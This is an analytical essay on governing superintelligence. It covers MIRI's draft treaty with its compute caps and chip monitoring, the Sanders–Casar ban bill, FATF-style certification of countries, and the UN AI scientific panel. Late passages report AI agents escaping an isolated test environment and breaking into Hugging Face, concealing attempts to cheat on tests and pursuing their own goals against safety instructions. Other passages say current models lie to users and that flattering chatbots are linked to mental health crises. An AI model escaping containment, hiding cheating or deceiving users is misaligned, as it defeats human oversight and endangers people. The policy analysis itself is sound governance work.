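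Article II sets limits on compute, and Article IV applies them. Nobody may use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train a model, or more than 10²³ to train an existing model further. These limits are low. By 2025 companies had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ operations, ten times the ceiling. Even DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model somewhat behind the frontier, took about 4 × 10²⁴. People could keep using such models but not train new ones on that scale.

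Training runs above 10²² operations need permission. The developer must report its code, data and expected compute, and American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve. Monitors can ask to examine the model at set points and can pause the run. They may also authorize special projects, for example in medicine.

Article III creates an Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, that decides unanimously. It also creates a Coalition Technical Body under the Council to track chips, evaluate models and update the limits. The Technical Body's director-general can change a limit in an emergency, but after thirty days the change needs the Council's approval.

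Articles V to VII deal with hardware. Members must move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth roughly $500,000 in 2025, into monitored facilities. The technical body also watches chip factories, and sales of advanced chips need its approval. If inspectors cannot verify what a facility's chips are doing, the facility must close.

This cap on unmonitored hardware backs up the limits on training. Sixteen H100s at full speed perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would need two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. They would pass 10²², the threshold for needing permission, in about a week. The hardware rule is therefore a strong barrier to very large secret runs but would do little to stop moderate ones.

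Articles VIII and IX restrict research, which is probably the draft's most contentious feature. Members must control or prohibit research into much more efficient training, training spread across many locations, and better AI chips. Narrow uses such as medical diagnosis remain legal. Each country names an agency to enforce the rules at home. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the restricted work, so governments could keep track of them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence.

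Article X protects whistleblowers and provides for inspections at short notice. The United States and China also commit to using their own intelligence services to check compliance. Article XI gives a country five days to answer an inquiry. If the Council confirms a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the country give up hardware or call for sanctions.

Article XII allows members to act against any state or group when there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence. They can restrict trade, freeze assets, impose visa bans and appeal to the UN Security Council. If these measures fail, or in an emergency, they may launch targeted cyber or military attacks on the facilities involved.

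The last three articles cover revision and withdrawal. Article XIII lets the technical body test new models, mostly in secret, to see whether the limits need to change. Article XIV requires a review conference every three years and the Council's consensus for any fundamental amendment. Article XV lets a state leave after twelve months' notice, during which the other states may make sure it does not keep the means to build superintelligence.

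MIRI does not expect governments to sign all this at once. It suggests that the United States and China start by tracking their own chips and promising not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure. They would then warn each other of major training runs and test verification methods together before negotiating binding limits.

### How the draft has changed

An earlier MIRI text, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by the institute's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It proposed an International Superintelligence Agency modeled on the chemical weapons inspectorate. All members would have a vote, and a fifteen-seat council, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council, could approve a short-notice inspection by simple majority.

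The November 2025 agreement replaced this agency with the two-country council and left most of the checking to American and Chinese intelligence. It also added a list of expressly permitted research methods and the gradual path to adoption. The May 2026 text summarizes that agreement without revising it. In the version published in conference proceedings in July, Scher and colleagues (2026) still warn that advances in AI could make the plan less effective.

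The two-country council is probably easier for Washington and Beijing to accept, but it weakens the international body. Because the Council decides unanimously, either country could apparently block an inspection of its own data centers, and the other would have to rely on its spies.

### ControlAI and the Sanders–Casar bill

Miotti co-wrote *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. In his 2026 essays, he leaves more to individual states. In *Persuasion*, he proposes that the United States ban superintelligence at home and negotiate an agreement with other countries based on "trust but verify." Members would use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence to deter non-members. Like Brundage, he would rely on the narrow supply chain for chips to monitor compliance. He adds that satellites can see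 large data centers, and notes that the Federation of American Scientists used free satellite images to follow the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates.

In September, Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* suggested starting with agreements between pairs of countries, backed by "credible deterrence." He wrote that this "does not mean a global regulator." His *TIME* essay that month, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026), urged governments not to wait for another warning shot. A British bill that Alex Sobel MP introduced on September 8 would ban superintelligence at home and require the government to push for a worldwide ban. ControlAI has also given American lawmakers a draft bill that would leave other AI development alone.

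Miotti wants to ban superintelligence without slowing AI for defense, science and business. MIRI would halt general-purpose AI development far earlier, because nobody can say at what point it becomes dangerous. Miotti's plan would restrict much less AI development, but his *Persuasion* and September essays do not specify where legal development would end.

Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently forbid superintelligence. It would also pause work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The department would adjust that threshold every year. After the pause, companies would need federal approval before deploying advanced systems. Some violators could face 20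 years in prison. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that current employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill.

The bill would make a worldwide ban on superintelligence the aim of American foreign policy, pursued through international agreements, coordination with allies and export controls, according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The sponsors' summary does not mention an international agency. The American pause would begin without waiting for China, and MIRI considers that kind of unilateral restraint insufficient. Casar acknowledged to reporters that some people in the industry oppose a mandatory pause without an international agreement. He replied that no other industry sets its own rules according to its own tolerance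 for risk. His reply supports regulation but does not address the fear that China would overtake the United States.

The bill had little chance in the Republican Congress. Democrats won both houses in November, and Sanders intends to revive it in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Trump, who told the UN he opposes a "globalist scheme to control" AI, could still veto it.

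### The treaties that serve as models

MIRI modeled its first article on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Under that treaty, the five states that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 could keep them, but promised not to pass them on and to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament. The other members gave up the right to nuclear weapons and accepted inspections. In return, the treaty recognized their right to civilian nuclear technology.

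The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left and then tested a bomb. A state can leave on three months' notice. MIRI's draft treaty requires twelve months because MIRI thinks a ban on superintelligence would fail if even one country left and built it, as North Korea did with nuclear weapons.

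A ban on superintelligence would start on more equal terms, since no country has a superintelligence to keep. The leading states would sacrifice the most, and Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would give up its technological lead. Other countries might receive security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. But the two leading states would control the Council, so smaller states could still complain that the treaty privileges a few countries.

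Unlike the chemical weapons ban, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a huge secret weapons program. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 created an inspectorate, the OPCW. By 2023 its members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, and inspectors verified the destruction. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of another, and only a three-quarters vote of the executive council can stop it. But no member demanded one in the convention's first 25 years, and Syria went on using chemical weapons after joining in 2013.

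Today's largest training runs are more like chemical production because they need big, expensive sites that inspectors can visit. Research on better algorithms is more like biology because a small team can do it in an ordinary building and most of it has peaceful uses. The chemical weapons model therefore supports MIRI's rules on chips better than its rules on research.

The book's draft also cites the protocol against blinding laser weapons as an example of states heading off a dangerous new technology. The draft's annotations concede that the protocol does not stop anyone from testing such a laser or making one by accident. A superintelligence ban would have to prevent both testing and accidental creation.

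### Defining superintelligence

A ban on superintelligence must define it before it exists. The book's draft covers any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, an ability no inspector could safely test. The American bill's definition narrowed within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a September 3 summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, covered systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks. The bill that Sanders introduced on September 23 covers AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity.

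Supporters answer that governments can ban measurable steps toward superintelligence. MIRI's limits on compute work this way, and the book's draft presumes that anyone who breaks them is trying to build superintelligence. The bill also bans "precursor characteristics," such as a system's ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify its own functions. Compute is easier to measure than these precursors are to define, but it is a rougher guide to danger. Since Scher and colleagues report that current models lie to users, a loose reading of the bill could outlaw products now on sale.

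### Keeping the limit ahead of progress

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given level of ability by two-thirds every year. At that rate, after about two years a training run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what used to take 10²⁵. To give the same protection, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall below one chip within three years, and within five it would reach ordinary home computers. They doubt that governments could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, delivered about two years' worth of gains at once.

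That is their reason for restricting research as well as hardware. They say research bans are normally a bad idea, but that without one the limits on chips would stop working. Their plan for enforcing the ban assumes that only a small number of people can do the research. That assumption weakens as AI takes over more of the work. Meta's chief AI officer warned in November 2026 that forthcoming models could automate the research.

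Existing models are another difficulty, because the draft lets people keep using them on the assumption that they are safe enough. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if a company had already trained a system able to cause catastrophe, governments would also have to control its use, by more invasive means. The agents that broke into Hugging Face needed no further training to do it. MIRI wrote the draft for the models of 2025, and letting people keep using existing models becomes harder to defend with each stronger generation.

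### Force and concentrated power

The clause on military attacks creates a risk that a ban meant to prevent catastrophe could start a war. MIRI answers that governments frightened of a rival's superintelligence might attack anyway. Its draft would require them to try other means first except in an emergency, justify the attack publicly, limit the damage and stop once the dangerous work stopped. The Council would review whether an attack was necessary and proportionate, but its decisions would have to be unanimous, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself. The threat of attack would also deter a small country more than either of them, since both have nuclear weapons.

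Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse the powers to gather chips into monitored sites and keep track of researchers. They reply that the present course is worse, because between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence with little public oversight. They propose narrow legal powers, joint control by several countries and transparency as safeguards. However, Article XIII limits transparency by keeping the results of model tests mostly secret. Their comparison also assumes that someone could control a superintelligence, but the case for a ban includes the claim that nobody yet can. Their reply therefore works best as an answer to people who are more hopeful about control than MIRI is.

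### How a ban would end

MIRI presents its ban as temporary, though it might last decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once researchers have spent years solving safety problems and agree that their methods work. Governments would also need strong protection against misuse and a cautious development project under worldwide monitoring. Leaders might add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power. Scher and colleagues say a five-year halt could greatly reduce the risk but might not be long enough.

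The proposed treaty's fifteen articles, as MIRI summarizes them, contain no test for ending the ban. Because the Council must agree on fundamental amendments, either the United States or China could keep the ban in force indefinitely, or leave with a year's notice. Researchers would also have to judge their methods on systems weaker than superintelligence, so even a long record of success would leave some doubt. Scher and colleagues recognize that leaders might one day have to weigh, under pressure, the chance that a secret project breaks the ban against the danger of ending it and building superintelligence themselves.

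## The case for a standards body that certifies countries

A ban on superintelligence would need a treaty, and an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency would need inspectors inside company buildings. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, thinks states could begin without either. They would set up a body that writes safety standards and judges whether each government makes its own AI companies follow them. National regulators would inspect the companies. This approach is usually called jurisdictional certification.

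Supporters of a body that certifies countries point to finance, aviation and shipping, where such bodies have worked for decades. The Carnegie Endowment observed in 2024 that people who borrow institutions from other fields for AI seldom examine how well those institutions fit. In this case, the fit depends mostly on who punishes a country that fails to meet the standards, because none of the existing bodies does so alone.

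### How the existing bodies get results

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) grew out of one short paragraph in the declaration of the G7's 1989 summit. It began with 16 members and now has 40, including every major financial center. It assesses countries rather than individual banks. In a "mutual evaluation," experts from other countries review a country's defenses against money laundering and terrorist financing. They check whether the country has written the FATF's 40 recommendations into law. According to Silent Eight, a company that sells compliance software to banks, they also check how well the laws work in practice.

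A country with serious gaps goes on a grey list and agrees to a plan for closing them. The black list is for the worst cases, such as North Korea and Iran. The FATF cannot fine anyone or freeze an account, but it tells its members to apply extra checks to dealings with blacklisted countries. Trager explains that a bank can face fines in the billions and lose the partners it needs to clear dollar payments if it mishandles a risky customer. Many banks therefore stop doing business with blacklisted countries, which lose most of their access to world finance. Grey-listed countries pay more for banking and attract less investment.

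Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, in a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, estimated that grey-listing reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. They studied emerging and developing economies, so a rich country might suffer less. In 2016 Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki analyzed records of international bank payments and found that grey-listed countries received up to 10 percent fewer payments from abroad, while the number they sent did not change. Both effects are hard to separate from other problems those countries had at the time.

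The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each state oversees its airlines and airports, and publishes the results. It cannot ground an aircraft, but the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) judges other countries by ICAO's standards and can bar their airlines from the United States. The European Union and China have related policies. After the FAA downgraded Mexico in May 2021, Mexican airlines could not add flights to the United States until the FAA restored the rating in September 2023. ICAO also helps countries fix their problems. After it audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train officials.

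The International Maritime Organization also audits states, but port officials impose the penalties. They can board a visiting foreign ship, and detain it or refuse it entry if it falls short of the standards. Ships from a country that no longer meets the standards are more likely to face these measures. Ships from elsewhere that have called at that country's ports may also face costly inspections and delays. Shipowners therefore want their governments to pass the audits.

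### The 2023 plan for AI

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) adapted this arrangement to AI. It proposed an International AI Organization that would certify states rather than companies. The organization would cover only civilian AI, because private companies led the field and the authors did not want civilian rules to wait for slow arms control negotiations. Two of the report's twelve authors worked at Microsoft, and another, Anka Reuel, had recently co-written the *Economist* essay that called for an international agency.

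The 2023 report sketches one possible set of standards, under which a certified country would have to license frontier models, the companies that train them, and large data centers. A developer would need a national regulator's permission to train any frontier model above a set amount of compute, for example 10²⁴ operations, and would submit details of the training method, data and hardware beforehand. This threshold would change as algorithms improved. A company's license would depend on its security and its record of following the rules. Data centers with more than about 1,000 advanced chips could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers. MIRI's draft treaty also uses 10²⁴, but as a limit that nobody may exceed.

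The organization would check that a country had adopted the standards in law and could reliably enforce them. A small state without a capable regulator could ask the organization to monitor its companies directly, but the state would impose any penalties. The board could reserve seats for the countries most advanced in AI, as the IAEA's board does for nuclear technology. Other seats could go to other states, technical experts and civil society.

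Certification would matter because member states would refuse to import products that depend on AI from an uncertified country, and could also refuse to sell it chips. In the strictest version, a country would have to write these restrictions into its own law to be certified. Normally, some government has to accept political damage to punish a rule-breaker. With the restrictions already in law, punishment would follow unless a government acted to prevent it. Trager and colleagues admit that this version would be harder to launch, and that if a major market left, other members might drop their restrictions too. They think the measures are compatible with world trade law, which allows exceptions for safety and national security.

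The plan also responds to the fear that foreign inspectors would steal companies' secrets. American officials would inspect American companies, and Chinese officials would inspect Chinese ones. But people need to know the state of the art to write good standards. To set a compute threshold, for instance, they must know how much current algorithms can do with a given amount of compute. Trager and colleagues suggest that a state could recommend a standard without giving the technical reason, though they concede that other states might find this less persuasive.

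### The proposals of 2026

Trager's December 2026 article in *Foreign Affairs* keeps the certificates and trade penalties, but its example standards respond to a year in which AI agents broke out of their test environments. Members might ban models that pose serious biological risks or threaten critical infrastructure, and require companies to accept outside monitoring and safety tests. They might restrict recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds the next generation of AI with little human involvement, to cases with strict supervision and a way to stop it. Companies that rent out computing power would supply data to help the body monitor compliance, somewhat as banks report suspicious payments.

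Trager expects it to be easy to see whether a country has adopted the standards, because laws are public. Inspectors would not have to visit California, for example, to learn whether the United States requires companies to report AI incidents. But reading a law does not show whether officials enforce it, so the FATF also evaluates results.

Trager also lists goods that states could withhold from a country that didn't meet the standards. The Netherlands could withhold chipmaking machines, Germany precision optics, South Korea memory chips, and Japan and Taiwan chipmaking materials.

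Shlomit Wagman, who chaired the FATF's risk group and ran Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, reached a similar idea through her work in finance. In *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, Wagman (2026) rejects the nuclear comparison because private companies, not states, develop advanced AI. She thinks banks are a better model, since they compete fiercely across borders and no single bank can contain the risks they create together.

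Wagman would begin with broad commitments on risks that governments already agree about, then judge countries and companies by results, because detailed technical rules would be out of date within months. Panels of independent experts from government and industry would do the judging. Trager's body would certify only governments, though it would gather information from companies.

In September, *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposed that states agree in advance on warning signs and how to respond to them. The signs might include AI doing a fast-growing share of AI research, models becoming better at manipulating their tests, or an unusual jump in compute use. If the signs indicated that a dangerous capability was approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, specified kinds of development would slow or pause. Wagman considers perfect verification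 impossible and wants cheating to be detectable and to carry serious enough consequences that governments choose to comply.

Governments can found such a body quickly if they want to. In 1944, 52 governments negotiated ICAO's founding convention in about a month. One opportunity is Britain's G20 presidency, which begins in December 2026. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants a "pact" on common AI standards at the Manchester summit in November 2027, according to a Greek summary of a Politico report. Few people know what form the pact would take, and the summit is much later than Trager's timeline of a few months would require.

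### An example

A hypothetical country, Norland, has one strong AI company, which trains its models on imported chips and sells the models abroad. Norland's law requires outside experts to test every frontier model before release, so the international body has certified the country. The company hears that a rival is about to launch and asks Norland's regulator to waive the biological safety test for its new model. The regulator agrees, and the company releases the model.

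A foreign cloud provider's data shows that the company trained a model above the threshold. The international body asks for the test results, and Norland has none. Reviewers from other countries find nothing wrong with Norland's law, but its regulator has failed to enforce it. If the body follows the FATF's practice, Norland gets to comment on a draft report before the members vote to put the country on a grey list. Norland agrees to take the model offline until experts have tested it, protect the regulator from political pressure, and show that the regulator handles the next few releases properly.

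The company's business suffers even though no foreign official has entered its offices. Chip suppliers ask for more paperwork and deliver later. A hospital chain abroad chooses another model because it worries that its own regulator will object. The company now has a reason to want a regulator that foreigners trust. If Norland misses its deadlines, the members blacklist it, and their laws then stop exports of chips and cloud computing to Norland and imports of products built on the untested model. To get off the list, Norland has to show reviewers that its regulator does its job.

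The penalties may deter Norland and others from waiving the next test, but they come too late to prevent this release. If the company had published the model itself for anyone to download, taking it offline would not remove the copies people had already downloaded.

### Weak standards

A body that works by consensus may end up with standards that every member already meets. Philippe Metzger, head of the standards organization IEC, says in Stokel-Walker's *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (2026) that consensus has become much harder to reach in a more fragmented world. Countries can also adopt a standard without following it. In 2021, 194 states adopted UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, but Perfil's *El lastre geopolítico de la gobernanza de la IA* reports that they have applied it unevenly.

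Trager and colleagues would limit the common standards to threats to public safety, where governments' interests overlap most, and let smaller groups of countries agree on stricter rules. That makes agreement easier but does not ensure that the standards reduce danger. Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett (2021) warn in *AI Certification* that a certificate can fail because people do not really follow its rules or because following them does not achieve the goal. The FATF reports that average compliance with its recommendations rose from 36 percent in 2012 to 76 percent in 2022. But Trager and colleagues acknowledge that trends in money laundering are hard to measure, so those figures do not show how much crime the rules prevented. In AI, a government could enforce every required test while companies built models that the tests did not suit.

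A certificate based on civilian law would also fail to cover military AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that national AI rules often exempt defense and national security, as the European Union's AI Act does. A government could therefore pass every review and still build a dangerous system in a military laboratory. Trager and colleagues accept this limit in their plan, but they hope that experience with civilian rules will help states negotiate military ones later.

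### Large and small states

The FATF's treatment of powerful countries gives smaller ones reason to be suspicious. Its 2016 evaluation gave the United States the lowest possible rating for its rules on disclosing who really owns companies, but the FATF never put the country on its grey list. Congress later passed a disclosure law, and in 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but its members did not blacklist Russia despite Ukraine's repeated requests.

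An AI body could have the same problem. Trager would give the United States and China permanent seats in a core group that decides by consensus, though both would have to follow the rules. Either country could block its own listing unless countries under review lost their vote. Poorer countries might also have to accept standards that others wrote. According to Perfil, countries that join the OECD's Global Partnership on AI already have to endorse principles that many of them had no part in writing.

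Certification need not be a heavy burden on poorer countries. Most have no company that trains frontier models, so they would have little to regulate at first. Countries with few experts could use the monitoring service that Trager and colleagues propose. The Responsible AI Institute proposes regional organizations like the FATF's, which adapt global standards to local conditions. It also notes that critics accuse the FATF of setting too many requirements, which are harder for small regulators to meet. These measures would not address the complaint that the strongest countries might escape punishment because the body would depend on their support.

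### Slow reviews

South Africa's FATF case took about six years. Evaluators visited in late 2019, the FATF grey-listed the country in February 2023, and it left the list in October 2025. The pandemic caused some of the delay, but the process also gives countries time to fix problems before listing them. An AI company can release several generations of models in six years.

The body could act faster in emergencies. The FATF adopted new rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the attacks of September 11, 2001. States can also act before an international review ends. In 2015, Britain stopped flights to and from the Egyptian resort of Sharm el-Sheikh on its own authority after a Russian airliner that had taken off from there crashed in the Sinai desert. A chip-exporting country could likewise suspend sales while reviewers were still collecting evidence.

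Wagman's warning signs would also help, because governments would have decided how to respond before the danger arrived. For this to work, companies would have to measure the signs and report them honestly, and somebody would need the power to order a pause. Reviewers who visited every few years could not provide that.

### Countries that make their own models and chips

Norland gave in because it imported its chips and sold its models abroad. The United States needs other countries less. American companies control about 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10 percent, according to an article in Foreign Affairs. The FATF's lists hurt partly because banks fear losing access to dollars, which the United States controls. American companies also design the most advanced AI chips. The United States would therefore supply much of an AI body's power to punish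 other countries and be the hardest country to punish.

In principle, other countries could pressure the United States by cutting off its chip supply, because American companies rely on Taiwanese factories that use Dutch machines. But a cutoff would cost Taiwan and the Netherlands enormous sales and damage their relations with an important protector, so the threat isn't very credible. China is easier to cut off from advanced chips, but American export controls already restrict its supply, so the body would have less to take away. Members could also bar Chinese models from their markets, but China could still offer them elsewhere. In *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, McFaul expects developing countries to ignore American warnings if China offers them cheaper AI and they have no good alternative.

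Both countries' companies do want to sell abroad. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and South Africa join the European Union's members in using access to their markets to put pressure on the companies directly, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). Companies would have to test their models before release and accept independent audits to sell in any of these markets. The rule would apply to an American company whether or not the American government had a certificate.

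Certification also assumes that a country has a national regulator to judge. The US federal process for preventing harm from powerful models was still voluntary in November 2026, while California's law imposed binding duties, Biometric Update reported. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested in July that the government and the industry might agree on a regulator for frontier AI modeled on FINRA, the private organization that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. Until the United States has such a regulator, reviewers might have to refuse to certify the country with the most powerful AI companies.

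Trager thinks the body would be worth founding even if the United States and China stayed out at first, because it would reduce risks from other countries and affect what American and Chinese companies could sell in those countries. He does not claim it could stop a secret government project, which would take chip tracking and on-site inspections. He sees certification and a global register of computing power as preparation for a later treaty organization with stronger powers.

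## The case for shared science and an open forum first

A body that certifies countries needs standards, and governments will struggle to write them while they disagree about the danger. Many scientists and diplomats therefore want to begin with the evidence. They argue that a state will keep a rule that becomes a burden only if it accepts the reasons for the rule and helped write it. Otherwise its leaders can dismiss the rule as a foreign imposition and drop it.

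In October 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, called in the *Financial Times* for an AI equivalent of the IPCC. They thought lawmakers understood too little about the technology to regulate it well. The same month Demis Hassabis told the *Guardian* that the world should start with a panel of that kind, then build something like CERN for AI safety, and perhaps one day add an inspectorate like the IAEA. Demands for a say in international AI governance have come mainly from governments that had no part in the early agreements on AI.

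### How the climate panel works

Two UN bodies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, set up the IPCC in 1988, and 195 governments now belong to it. It assesses published research and does none of its own. Governments decide what a report will cover and nominate experts, and a bureau that the governments elect picks the authors, who work unpaid. The authors write several drafts, which outside experts and then governments criticize. The 2021 report on the physical science of climate change had 234 authors, who had to address about 78,000 comments.

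Few ministers read a report of that size, so the politics centers on its "summary for policymakers." Government delegates approve the summary line by line, by consensus. The scientists attend and can refuse a change that contradicts the full report, so governments can soften or delete a finding but can't easily insert a false one. In Berlin in 2014, delegates cut figures from a summary because the figures broke down emissions growth by countries' income. The full report kept the underlying analysis.

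This bargaining is slow, but it makes disputing the science later awkward for a government. The panel's first report came out in 1990, and states signed the UN climate convention two years later. But approving a summary doesn't commit a government to act on it. In December 2018 the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to let a climate conference "welcome" a report whose summary governments had approved by consensus two months earlier. Global carbon emissions from fossil fuels are more than 60 percent higher than in 1990. Agreed science helped states open climate negotiations, but it has not made them keep strict rules.

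Efforts to protect the ozone layer went better. In 1987, while scientists were still establishing what had caused the hole over Antarctica, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limits ozone-destroying chemicals. The treaty provided for regular scientific assessments, and governments tightened the limits as the evidence grew. This precedent supports creating a scientific panel for AI, but not delaying rules until the panel has finished its work.

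### The UN's panel on AI

The UN General Assembly created the AI counterpart of the climate panel by consensus on August 26, 2025, in a resolution that also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, Iraq's delegate, speaking for China and the Group of 77, a large bloc of developing countries, wanted help for poorer countries to build their own expertise. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, stressed the panel's scientific independence.

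The UN General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in February 2026 from more than 2,600 candidates. They serve in a personal capacity until February 2029, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Like the climate scientists, they review existing research, but they can publish far sooner because they do not have to negotiate their wording with governments. This also means that no government has endorsed their findings.

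The consensus of 2025 ended when the United States asked for a recorded vote on the 40 names, which the Assembly approved by 117 to 2. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting no, while American allies in Europe and Asia voted yes along with Russia and China, the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk reported. Lauren Lovelace of the US mission called the panel a serious overreach and objected to the way the UN had chosen its members. She said the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence.

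The panel only writes reports, so states cede no authority to it. But the vote weakens the case for starting with science, which assumes that the important states will accept a common source of facts. The most important is the United States, which holds most of the world's AI computing power.

The panel's preliminary report came out at the start of July 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, co-chairs the panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. He said science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm as it grew more capable, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*. The report also covered jobs, cyberattacks, child safety and the environment. It linked chatbots that flatter their users to severe mental health crises, some of them fatal.

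The co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicize the panel's evidence. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a Brookings Institution account, also records the report's warning that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence could quote that warning against anyone who wants to agree on the facts before making rules. By the report's estimate, the length of software task AI agents can handle is doubling every four to seven months. A climate assessment cycle, by comparison, takes six or seven years.

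Some researchers also doubt the panel's independence. A week after the report came out, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three colleagues argued in Tech Policy Press that it "does not establish" that independence.

The panel then showed that it could work quickly. It had planned short briefs on the environment, child safety and how well existing rules perform, but its first brief, published on September 21, covered the Hugging Face break-in of July. The panel defined loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that the three conditions researchers had long named for it had now come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allows the pursuit.

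dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in the period the panel examined, and that some concealed their attempts to cheat on the test. The panel's plainest lesson was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. It worried more that present training methods can give agents goals of their own, which they then pursue while knowingly violating safety instructions. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not find that uncertainty reassuring.

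The experts also suggested that AI safety might be becoming a matter of collective security, since a failure in one company can spread across borders. The same day, Guterres endorsed the brief and 22 countries called for states to explore creating an international institution. The brief is very unlikely to have caused that call, which diplomats would have drafted beforehand, but it gave governments a common account of the incident that did not come from OpenAI.

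### One laboratory for many countries

A panel can only summarize research that others have done. CERN shows how states can do the research together.

After the Second World War, no European country could afford accelerators like those in the United States, and physicists were leaving. In 1950 the American physicist Isidor Rabi proposed at a UNESCO conference in Florence that European states build a laboratory together. Twelve of them signed the convention founding CERN in 1953, and it took effect the following year. Members pay roughly in proportion to their national income, but each has one vote on the governing council. The convention bars the laboratory from military work and requires it to publish its results or make them generally available. In 1993 CERN gave the software behind the World Wide Web to the public.

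Gary Marcus has wanted a CERN for AI since 2017. He argued in the *New York Times* that university groups were too small, and companies too attached to their own products, to solve hard problems such as teaching machines to understand what they read. He thought an international project could solve them and make the results a public good. Companies have since built systems that read far better than any did in 2017, so the argument that only a joint laboratory could make such progress looks weaker, though the argument for making the results a public good is stronger.

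Later proposals focus more on danger than on scientific progress. In April 2023 Ian Hogarth, a British technology investor, proposed an "island" in the *Financial Times*, where researchers would work toward the most powerful AI inside one very secure facility, cut off from outside networks. Governments would outlaw attempts elsewhere, and nothing would leave the island for commercial use until researchers could prove it safe. Two months later the British government put Hogarth in charge of its new AI taskforce, which became the country's AI Safety Institute.

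Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis set out a similar plan in *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. The consortium would be the world's only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would enforce a moratorium on everyone else and share the benefits among themselves, while companies could keep building narrower systems. Miotti's later campaign for a ban emphasizes a joint laboratory less.

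In early 2025, Hassabis said he would favor a CERN for AGI, in which countries would do the last and most difficult research together and as safely as possible. He also wanted an inspectorate to watch for unsafe projects and a body with many member countries to decide how to use the results. His support matters because he runs DeepMind, one of the laboratories that such a project would have to absorb or replace. DeepMind has continued to develop frontier models since then.

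These plans include pooled funding like CERN's, but not its openness. CERN can publish everything because its results, such as measurements of the Higgs boson, are hard to use for harm. If a laboratory published its most capable models, criminals could use them as well as hospitals, so Hogarth's island would have to keep secrets, and its members would have to trust one another with them. One secure site would be easier to guard than many, but a failure there would involve the strongest system in the world. Isolation failed in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment that the company believed it had isolated.

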